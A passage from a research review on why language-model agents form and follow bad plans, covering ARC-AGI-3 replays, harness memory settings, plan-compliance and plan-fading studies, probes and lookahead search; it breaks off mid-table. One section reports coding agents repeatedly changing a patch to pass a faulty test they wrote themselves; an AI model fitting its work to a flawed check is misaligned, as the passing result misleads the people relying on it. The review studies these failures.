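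Only the mistaken analogies point clearly to pre-training. The cd82 failure looks more like the missing inference in the car wash question, and Opus's teleporting theory may have come from what was on the screen.

### Breakout in a game about keys

GPT-5.5's run on the game ls20 is the clearest example of a false analogy. ARC Prize describes ls20 as a game about key combinations. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 as writing that "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle", and that the object in the middle might be the ball.

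In Breakout, the player slides a paddle sideways to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. GPT-5.5's comparison to Breakout gave each shape on the screen a role and an expected behaviour. A player who believes this has no reason to experiment with key combinations and will instead try to steer the paddle, follow the ball and hit the bricks. According to ARC Prize, the models wasted their actions on tests of this kind. GPT-5.5 scored zero on ls20, where random play clears the first level about once in 355 attempts.

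The sentence about Breakout is only a guess ("it could be"), so on its own it is not a planning hallucination. The claim that the analogy dominated the run rests on ARC Prize's reading of the whole replay. The guess was a reasonable first one, because in most games a paddle-shaped object probably is a paddle. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid such resemblances, so an analogy that would often help in other games nearly always misleads here.

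After guessing that the game was Breakout, GPT-5.5 should have become less confident in that guess each time an action failed to break a brick. Because it held on to the guess, it also didn't collect evidence about the real rules, much as the greedy agent never tried the second courier.

### Confident theories and unsettled ones

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled on a theory early and acted on it. In cn04, it correctly discovered at step 23 that it should rotate a piece and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap and followed something along the top row that it mistook for a progress display.

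GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but did not commit to one. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, both models noticed the mirroring, and Opus used it to clear the first level. GPT-5.5 named the effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never built a plan on them.

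ARC Prize summarises this as wrong compression by Opus and a failure to compress by GPT-5.5. In the odds formula, Opus's odds rose to near certainty on little evidence, while GPT-5.5's never shifted enough for it to settle on a plan. Opus should have tested its theory before relying on it, and GPT-5.5 should have acted on the theory that fitted best.

Part of the contrast may come from the method. GPT-5.5's standard runs did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in an "analysis mode" that prompts the model to describe how it interprets the game. Repeated prompting may lead the model to offer more interpretations than it otherwise would.

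### Tea for a thirsty guard

It is hard to prove where GPT-5.5's idea of Breakout came from, but the source is easy to identify in an earlier case. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Doi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that an independent developer built to play Pokémon Blue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get past a thirsty guard in that game, the player must give him a drink from a vending machine. In two later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue.

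The agent came to believe several times that it needed the tea, and spent "many, many hours" trying to find the tea or give it to the guard. It had been told in its prompt that the game was Pokémon Blue, so it had a reason to set aside what it knew about the remakes. But nothing in the prompt ruled out the tea, and each failed search was only weak evidence that the game didn't contain it.

The agent's memory could make such errors worse. Its software summarised the history every 100 turns and kept a list of goals. When a false belief got into the goals and summaries, the agent reread it at every step, and the belief could take a very long time to undo. Comanici and colleagues call this "context poisoning". A belief that came from the prior can then look like evidence because it appears in the context.

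For a second run, the developer told the model to play like a complete newcomer and disregard its knowledge of events and item locations. The agent avoided several false beliefs from other Pokémon games, but the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge in a few critical places. This resembles the result of hiding names in the bandit tests. However, the evidence comes from two long runs, and the first was not a controlled comparison for the second.

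### What the harness discarded

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) gives a different explanation for its models' low scores, based on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, reasons privately before each action, but ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn.

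The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 frames fit, while a run can last for hundreds of moves.

OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

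When the harness drops old messages, the agent loses evidence it has gathered about the game. Deleting the reasoning removes the conclusions the agent drew from that evidence, and a model that must redo every inference at each turn may not reach the same conclusions again. Both versions used the same weights and therefore had the same pre-training prior, so a difference in priors can't explain the 25-point gap between them.

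The prior may still have contributed to the failures, because the restored observations could correct a false analogy without weakening the prior behind it.

In its experiment, OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in a higher score. It does not report a separate score for each setting, so how much each one contributed is unknown. It also does not report new runs by the two models that ARC Prize examined in its replay analysis.

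### Why replays cannot settle it

A model might suggest at move 200 that a game is Tetris, although something at move 30 had ruled that out. The model has overridden that evidence if the frame from move 30 is still in its context, and has lost the evidence if it isn't, but its reasoning would read the same either way. ARC Prize compared the reasoning with a winning strategy, which shows that a belief is wrong but not why the model held it.

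In cd82, truncation cannot explain why Opus did not immediately combine the two facts it needed, because they were only two steps apart. In ar25, Opus noticed the mirroring at step 4 and discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis. It then began inventing rules about punching holes and flipping objects. If its run had the same length limit, the frames from the first level had left its context well before then.

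Deleted reasoning may also explain some of GPT-5.5's indecision. A model that has to interpret the game again every turn will reopen questions it had already settled, which would look like GPT-5.5's switching from Tetris to Tower of Hanoi. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, Opus may have kept more of its reasoning than GPT-5.5, and the difference between them would be partly due to the harness.

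To separate the causes, researchers could check what was in the context at each bad move. They could also freeze the run there and put the old observation directly before the decision, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests. Counting false analogies with and without retained reasoning would be a simpler check.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted settings that are available to any customer and weren't developed for this benchmark, as long as testers report them and the cost. He ruled out harnesses made specifically for these games. Earlier tests had given the foundation reason for caution. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on bp35 it scored 0.0% either way. The Duke harness let the model search its own action history with code, so better access to past observations may have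 helped on tr87 too.

ARC Prize's testing policy now allows two kinds of results, each from a different harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the models can carry forward only the notes they save. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves private reasoning and uses compaction.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Official scores on the semi-private games rose quickly during 2026:

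| Model | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By 1 June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had interpreted them as pictures. In the same series of posts, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. It did not re-test the six earlier models, which presumably include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the early failures may therefore have happened because the old prompt did not make the value of notes clear.

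Opus 5's score comes from a single reasoning setting because there was no time to test others. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. Such equations specify how an object will move, unlike an observation such as "this looks like Pong."

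The results for GPT-6 Astra separate memory from other influences better than OpenAI's July experiment did, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
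| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. When its earlier reasoning was preserved and its history summarised, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Most of its missed score under the Standard harness was therefore due to limits on what it could carry from one turn to the next.

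Memory explains much less of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Under ARC Prize's harness, without retained private reasoning, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Astra also had a larger budget. Its run cost $26,098, although ARC Prize's policy limits runs to $10,000, but the extra spending alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

### Notes and tools

Under the Standard harness, Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. ARC Prize gives several examples from s5i5, a game in which the player changes the lengths and angles of coloured parts. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan. Another lists where to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In wa30, a note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

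Such notes briefly record the results of earlier experiments. They are also easy to check, because an agent can test a note that a click at (49,18) rotates something by clicking there. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise.

In a separate test, run in an advanced harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one with rules for combat and one that predicted where patrols would move. A fourth compared its predictions with what it observed. Neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% comes from this setup.

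Astra also played efficiently. At the maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could not have done this if it had spent long stretches testing false analogies. It may still have considered such analogies and quickly dropped them, but ARC Prize has not published a count of how often Astra's reasoning refers to known games.

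### What the rise leaves unexplained

The failures of spring 2026 were not a fixed limit of language-model agents, or even of the models that failed. With the same pre-training prior as when it mistook ls20 for Breakout, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) and 58.12% in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). Both systems had it write its theory of each game as a program and test it.

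By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without stating the harness for each. Other new models still fail. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November, although it solved 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in which a model infers a pattern from a few examples. Nobody has published a replay analysis showing whether these models fail because of false analogies, lost evidence or something else.

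It is also unclear how much the leading models have learned from similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could train a model on tasks like those in the earlier ARC tests. A model generates new tasks, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. The foundation believes that models had already trained densely on such tasks, whether or not their makers intended it. While solving a task from ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours.

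There is no comparable evidence that Astra trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. The foundation checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but its documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. A change in this gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much of a gap to expect from the difference in difficulty alone.

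Training on similar games would change a model's priors without reducing their influence. A model that had played thousands of abstract grid games would predict rotating parts, mirrored movement and hidden targets where GPT-5.5 predicted bricks and a paddle. Its first guesses would be better, so it could score well without getting better at abandoning wrong guesses. Researchers could test this with a new game that looks like a typical ARC-AGI-3 game but has different rules, counting how many actions the agent needs to abandon its first guess.

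## Stated plans and the actions that follow

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that it should rotate a piece and then place it, but then made different moves. A plan is text in the agent's context, and nothing in the loop forces the next action to match it. The shop's agent could write that it will take the parcel to the depot before five and then book a courier collection anyway. It could also write the mistaken plan about the collection but go to the depot, and the planning hallucination would do no harm.

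An agent's plan may not have caused an action that matches it, since the agent might have acted the same way without a plan. To test whether the plan caused the action, an experimenter has to remove or change the plan and see whether the actions change.

### Coding agents with altered plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did this with SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit a code repository and run commands in it. They analysed 21,120 attempts to fix real bugs by four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding. The agents did not write the plan themselves. SWE-agent's standard instructions supply it, and it has four phases:

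1. Navigate: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run new tests on the edited code.

A program labelled each action with a phase, and Liu and colleagues combined three fractions into a compliance score:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number planned. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of other kinds of activity in the run. Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order, so an agent that navigates, patches and submits gets 0.5 for each, 1 for fidelity and 0.63 overall.

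With the standard plan, Devstral went through the four phases in order most consistently, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Without the plan, most Devstral runs still went through the phases in the same order, while the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. Much of Devstral's apparent compliance was therefore its default behavior.

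The clearest conflict came from a reordered plan that put the patch before reproduction. On the bugs it fixed, Devstral scored 0.99 for coverage and 0.75 for order. A run that follows the old order scores exactly 0.75 under this plan, because three of the four phases are still in sequence, so Devstral seems to have kept almost entirely to the old order. The labelling makes other models' scores harder to interpret. As the paper describes it, a new test counts as reproduction only if it comes before the first edit, so an agent that followed the new order would appear to have skipped reproduction. This doesn't affect the conclusion about Devstral, because its high coverage means that it nearly always wrote tests before patching.

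Here a habit from training overrides an instruction, though the habit probably doesn't come from pre-training. Developers train coding models on many examples of bug fixing, and the standard plan is close to what several public agents use. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is also good practice, and Liu and colleagues interpret the result as agents preferring a workflow that suits them.

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, even those that had followed it loosely. The loss was small for Devstral and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least. But after repeated runs to allow for chance, each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed only without the plan. In the cases the researchers read, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test to reproduce the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it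 skipped the test and wrote the correct patch, possibly because it had seen the fix in training.

Liu and colleagues also report that agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Part of this result is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 bugs when the plan left out reproduction. It is unclear why deleting one line of the instructions would cause this.

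Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. This fits the researchers' earlier suspicion that a growing history of files and error messages weakens the plan's influence. But compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders must have helped the other three models in a way that the compliance score doesn't measure.

### A plan's effect on the next computation

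Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tried to measure this loss of influence inside the network. Their agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, did household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld and wrote its own plans. The method has three steps:

1. Before the agent's second action, a message asks it to list every action it will take. The agent writes the plan and continues with the task.
2. The researchers replay the same run, with the same observations, thoughts and actions, but leave out the request and the plan.
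3. Just before each action, they compare the vectors at the last position in the two versions, h_A with the plan and h_B without it.

The measure is

contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Before the plan, the contrast was below 10⁻⁸, as it should be for identical histories. Averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers, it was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, on 20 tasks, it fell 5.6-fold, from 0.382 to 0.068.

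The drop may not reflect forgetting, because the two histories also become more alike for other reasons. At the first measurement, one has just had a long exchange added and the other hasn't. One action later, both end with the same action and observation. An inserted message about the weather might therefore produce a similar drop. The agent also wrote the replayed thoughts with the plan in view, so they can carry parts of the plan into the history that is supposed to lack it.

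Mehta and Datta acknowledge most of these problems. They say that isolating the plan's content would require comparisons with filler text of the same length, shuffled plans, paraphrases and plans with parts removed. A test of forgetting would also need both versions to see the plan before one of them loses it. The pattern also didn't hold in a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before each action. There, the contrast grew over the run to about 0.13.

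The paper also looks at whether the fading comes before departures from the plan. In 31 runs that a judge model rated as poorly aligned with their plans, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first departure. Since the contrast falls quickly on average, this means little without the same figure for runs that kept to their plans.

In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the history for real. Each policy had 150 runs on 30 tasks:

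| What the agent could read | Success |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the original plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan recovered none of the loss. The cut had also removed observations and past actions, and an agent that no longer knows which cupboards it has searched can't do much with a plan to find a mug. Missing evidence seems to have caused the loss, much as in the ARC-AGI-3 runs whose test software cut the history. The paper gives no error margins because the task-by-task results no longer exist, but the gap between 57% and the other figures is too large to dismiss.

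Reminders thus helped the coding agents but did little in ALFWorld. The coding agents still had their history, and their plan was a general procedure that stays valid whatever the files contain. An ALFWorld plan instead names particular objects and places, which the agent guessed near the start.

### Plans that shift as the model writes

If plans do lose their hold, one possible reason is that the model's own text changes what it is planning. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, use "plan" for something the model never writes down, namely the information in its vectors about text it has yet to produce. They express it with Bayes' rule:

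P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Here I is the context and s is a complete response. P(s) is the prior over responses, and P(I | s) measures how well the context fits each one. In this account, text written by people differs from text the model would write, so a human prompt leaves the model uncertain about which response fits. The prior therefore has more influence at the start. As the model's own output fills the context, this uncertainty shrinks and the plan moves towards what the prompt called for. An early plan would therefore be a poor guide to later output.

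The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the first test, each model guessed the heights of random people in the UK, writing 60 numbers in a row from 69 starting values. A regression then predicted later numbers from the model's vectors. Predictions were much better for the next few numbers than for distant ones. For a number eight tokens ahead, about three guesses later, the fit improved as the sequence went on. R² (the share of variance explained) rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

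The theory predicts this result, but there are more mundane explanations. The models always chose their most probable next token, which tends to produce repeating patterns, and these are easy to predict without any planning. Each regression also used vectors with thousands of values to fit only 69 sequences, so it could have overfitted, and the paper describes no test on held-out sequences.

In the second test, which had a correct answer, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean between −50 and 50 and had to continue the series with 64 more. The researchers then gave each model only its own 64 numbers and asked for another continuation. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91 after the real samples and 9.39 after its own. With a true mean of 0, the two averages were −9.63 and −2.71. In the first continuation, the early bias mostly disappeared as the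 model generated more numbers.

The pattern was less regular than expected from the theory. When the mean was 30, Llama's first number was about right after real samples and too high after its own samples. Qwen's first number was significantly biased in four of the seven conditions after real samples and in two after its own, but no direct comparison between the two kinds of sample was significant.

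An agent's own text does not always correct its course. In the document tests, models resisted a contradicting source more once their earlier answer was in the conversation. The number tasks kept the prompt simple and the right answer stable. Yan and colleagues did not test free text, so it remains unknown whether an agent's opening plan is also its most prior-driven output.

### Better actions that agents do not choose

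The counting and letter-shifting experiments suggested that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap in agents, running Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 map to a goal and sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has discovered so far, so no evidence gets lost. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request.

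The agents often repeated actions in loops. In Grid, the smaller Qwen model got into a loop of alternating between two actions in 81.2% of its runs, and it reached the goal in only 12.6%.

The researchers calculated the value of each action to decide which was better. In Grid, this was the remaining distance to the goal on the known part of the map, with undiscovered cells counted as free. In WebShop, they let the agent continue 40 times from each product and averaged its final rewards. They trained linear probes to predict which action had the higher value. The table compares the agent's choices with the probes' at the same moments, as a percentage of decisions.

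| Environment and model | Agent chose the better action | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 58.3 | 1.8 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3 | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2 | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9 | 39.8 | 9.5 |

In Grid, the probe was almost never wrong, even on detours around obstacles, where the straight-line direction is misleading. In WebShop, the agents chose the better of two products about half the time, which is no better than chance.

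A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model in an accessible form, but it doesn't show that the model compared the actions and then ignored the result. The Grid probe was trained on 1,200 maps with the correct values supplied, so it may perform part of the computation itself. In WebShop, counting the words a product shares with the request was already a strong method.

Interventions are a better test because they show whether changing the represented value changes the choice. Luo and colleagues first pushed the model's vectors in the direction that the probe reads. This had little consistent effect, so the model apparently doesn't use that direction to choose. They then measured how the vectors change when the values really differ. In Grid, for example, they compared two prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. Adding the learned change to the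 vectors in later layers made the model favour the better action more consistently. Neither random changes of the same size nor a scrambled version had this effect.

They then used the two parts together during whole runs: the probe selected an action, and the learned change pushed the model towards it. In Grid, success over 100 maps rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen. In WebShop, the larger Qwen's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other two models gained about 0.03 to 0.04. These gains are modest. In Grid, the probe found the best move at least 97% of the time, so an agent that always followed it should have reached the goal far more often.

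The prompts did not ask for reasoning, and only GPT-OSS reasoned without being asked, at its lowest reasoning setting. The gap may be much smaller in current agents, which can compare their options in writing before they act.

### Choosing the step that looks best

An agent can also act on its judgement at every step and still fail, because the judgement covers only the next step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, describe such an agent with the rule

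π(s) = the action a with the highest score û(s, a)

where û is how good an action looks in state s. Suppose that at four o'clock the parcel agent scores a visit to the bank next door at 0.9 and the drive to the depot at 0.6. It goes to the bank first and reaches the depot after five. Each score may be a fair opinion of the errand itself, but neither takes the closing time into account. The paper proves that this rule can be arbitrarily bad. For any score that prefers one action to another, someone can construct a task in which the preferred action leads to nothing and the other to a reward of any size.

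To study this search failure on its own, the researchers used questions whose answers lie a few links away in a network of facts. Each question came with a section of the network that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so the agent lacked no evidence. They also identified traps, first steps that look best but lead away from the answer. Their remedy, FLARE, works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a few possible actions.
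2. FLARE simulates what could follow each one, by default three steps ahead, and returns more often to promising or neglected branches, much as UCB1 does with slot machines.
3. The model compares the simulated paths and scores them as wholes.
4. FLARE passes each path's score back to the actions along it.
5. The agent takes only the best first action, observes the result and plans again.

The table compares it with three simpler strategies. Beam search keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by the scores of their individual steps.

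| Strategy | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first step, the strategies did equally well, and when they forced a first step that was a trap, all of them failed. Most of the difference between strategies therefore came from the first decision. On one of the three question sets, average accuracy over eight combinations of model and agent software rose from 59.8% with the simplest strategy to 71.8% with FLARE.

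Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning, but their conclusion depends heavily on defining reasoning as choosing the best next step. A model can look ahead by writing out the consequences of several options before choosing one. In their ALFWorld test, an agent trained by trial and error to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. The main tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which predate most reasoning models.

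Search failure and the influence of the pre-training prior may be harder to separate than these experiments suggest. The score û comes from the model's sense of what is plausible, so a step can score well because it is common. The researchers did not vary how familiar the traps were.

### Plans written before seeing the data

The strongest evidence that a plan can govern an agent comes from a much newer model. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave coding agents data from machines such as bearings, engines and batteries. Within two hours, each agent had to deliver a program that predicts, for example, how long a machine will last, and the researchers then ran the program on machines it had never seen. The test covers 24 datasets. The score is

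S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

where E is the program's error and B that of a simple baseline, so 50 means that the agent halved the baseline's error.

After each run, a separate session turned the finished design into a plan of about 500 words that contained no code. Another agent then had to carry out the plan, departing from it only where it conflicted with the task. The main comparison was between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model from the same developer. In a further condition, each model wrote its plans from the task description, documentation and file layout, without seeing any measurements.

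| Plan written by | Had its author worked with the data? | Score when Luna carried it out | Score when Astra carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Yes | 36.8 | 44.2 (its own run, no plan supplied) |
| Luna | Yes | 31.0 (its own run, no plan supplied) | 31.5 |
| Astra | No | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna | No | 26.0 | 28.0 |

With Luna's plans, Astra's performance fell almost exactly to Luna's level. On 16 of the 44 test splits where a comparison was informative, its predictions were identical to Luna's, even though Astra wrote all of its code from scratch. The plans continued to influence Astra's actions throughout. They were also far more specific than "reproduce the bug", down to the settings of the statistical model, and Astra could reread them at any time.

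Committing to a plan written before seeing the data lowered Astra's score by 14.7 points (from 44.2 to 29.5) and Luna's by 5.0 (from 31.0 to 26.0). Astra started with a higher score, but it also lost a larger share of it, a third compared with a sixth for Luna. Astra's blind plans scored about 1.5 points higher than Luna's regardless of which model implemented them, and 1.4 to 3.8 points higher in repeat runs, so bad initial ideas do not explain its loss. After both models had worked with the data, the gap between their designs was much wider, at 5.8 points when Luna implemented them and 12.7 when Astra did.

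Astra's lead appeared when it could try ideas on the data and drop those that failed. Its blind plans did not keep most of that lead, as they should have if strong models did well mainly because they start with better expectations. This is evidence against the general claim that priors dominate capable agents, at least where an agent can easily test its ideas. General knowledge still helped on the 16 best-known datasets, where the blind plans came within 8 to 12 points of Astra's own designs, compared with 27 to 30 points short on the eight less-known ones.

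The experiment measures how much agents lose from being bound to an early plan, rather than from writing one. The agents had the data while they carried out the blind plans, but their instructions kept them from redesigning anything. An agent that plans first and may then revise could lose much less. When Luna received Astra's blind plans as advice, its score changed little.

### Confidence and results

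In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent built on Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and at one point told customers that it would deliver goods in person. This was a planning hallucination, because the agent had no body, and it stated the plan without any apparent doubt. But one such statement can't show whether an agent is overconfident about its plans in general.

To measure that, a researcher needs a forecast from the agent before each task and a check of the result afterwards. If pᵢ is the probability of success that the agent gives for task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over n tasks

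overconfidence = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

An agent that forecasts a 90% chance of success for each of ten deliveries and completes six has an overconfidence of 0.3. An agent with the same results that forecasts 60% every time would score zero, even though its forecasts can't be used to predict which deliveries will fail. A good test therefore also checks whether failed tasks received lower forecasts than successful ones.

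The experiments on plans measure agents' actions and results but not their forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that 8.6% of Astra's programs and 20.7% of Luna's did worse than the simple baseline on unseen machines. The agents had tested their programs only on the machines they had data for. Asking the agents for a forecast when they delivered the programs would have shown whether they expected any of these failures.

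## Agents that write down and test rules about their environment

Making a forecast before each action can also help an agent correct its plans. Suppose the shop's agent writes "When I book a collection on a Thursday, the courier comes that afternoon". If no courier comes, the agent can replace the claim and read the correction the following week. In principle, this addresses three of the faults behind bad plans. The failed forecast supplies evidence the agent had not collected, the written record keeps that evidence from getting lost, and a specific rule may outweigh a general habit. How well this works depends heavily on who checks the claim and against what.

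### How EvoBelief adopts and drops rules

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe an agent whose language model stays fixed while a separate program keeps a store of rules. Each rule has the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds, action A produces outcome Y. The store starts empty, and the agent repeats this cycle:

1. The model drafts an action without seeing the rules. It then predicts the outcome of the draft and of a few alternatives.
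2. The program looks for adopted rules that apply. They can change a prediction, rule out the draft, or combine into a short plan that replaces it.
3. The agent acts, and the program compares the outcome with the prediction.
4. A mismatch produces one or more candidate rules. If a heated sample decomposes, for example, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel. A candidate can't guide the task, but it can justify an experiment if the result would change what the agent does next.
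5. Later outcomes support a candidate, contradict it or leave it undecided. The program adopts it after support from at least two episodes and two different objects.
6. A counterexample narrows an adopted rule to the cases that the evidence still supports. If too little support remains, the program suspends the rule, and it retires the rule when repeated counterexamples leave none.

If an agent succeeds because it followed a rule, the program doesn't count that success as further support for the rule.

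In EvoBelief, the part of the model that chooses actions receives neither the rules nor any notice when the program replaces its draft. The program overrules the model rather than making it give evidence more weight, so the results can't show whether the model itself would follow a recorded rule that contradicts its prior.

### From cold bread to a cold mug

One of the paper's examples uses Claude Haiku 4.5 in ALFWorld, a household simulator. After the agent cooled some bread in task 74, the program formed a candidate rule that "cool object with fridge" works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The same thing happened with a lettuce in task 76, and the program adopted the rule because it now had evidence from two objects and two episodes.

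Task 79 was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent was holding the mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge, and the model proposed cooling the mug from there. Without the rule, the model predicted that the mug would become cool. The rule changed the prediction to "no effect" because the agent was not at the fridge, and the program inserted a move to the fridge. The agent then cooled the mug there and finished the task in ten decisions.

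A control version, Frozen WM, uses the same model and makes the same kind of predictions but has no learned rules. It tried to cool the mug from the countertop, received the message "Nothing happens", and did not recover within the 50-decision limit. Its plan relied on an effect that the action did not have. This may have been an override, but the message did not mention distance, so the agent may not have known what to change.

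### Results where the prior is mostly right

ALFWorld and the text-based laboratory ScienceWorld mostly work as a model would predict. Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with Frozen WM, ReAct (a standard agent that alternates reasoning and acting), and WorldEvolver, which stores past episodes and facts but does not test them as EvoBelief does. In half of the runs, every agent could also read up to four relevant observations from earlier tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, out of 134 in ALFWorld and 90 in ScienceWorld.

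| Environment, model and memory | ReAct | Frozen WM | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
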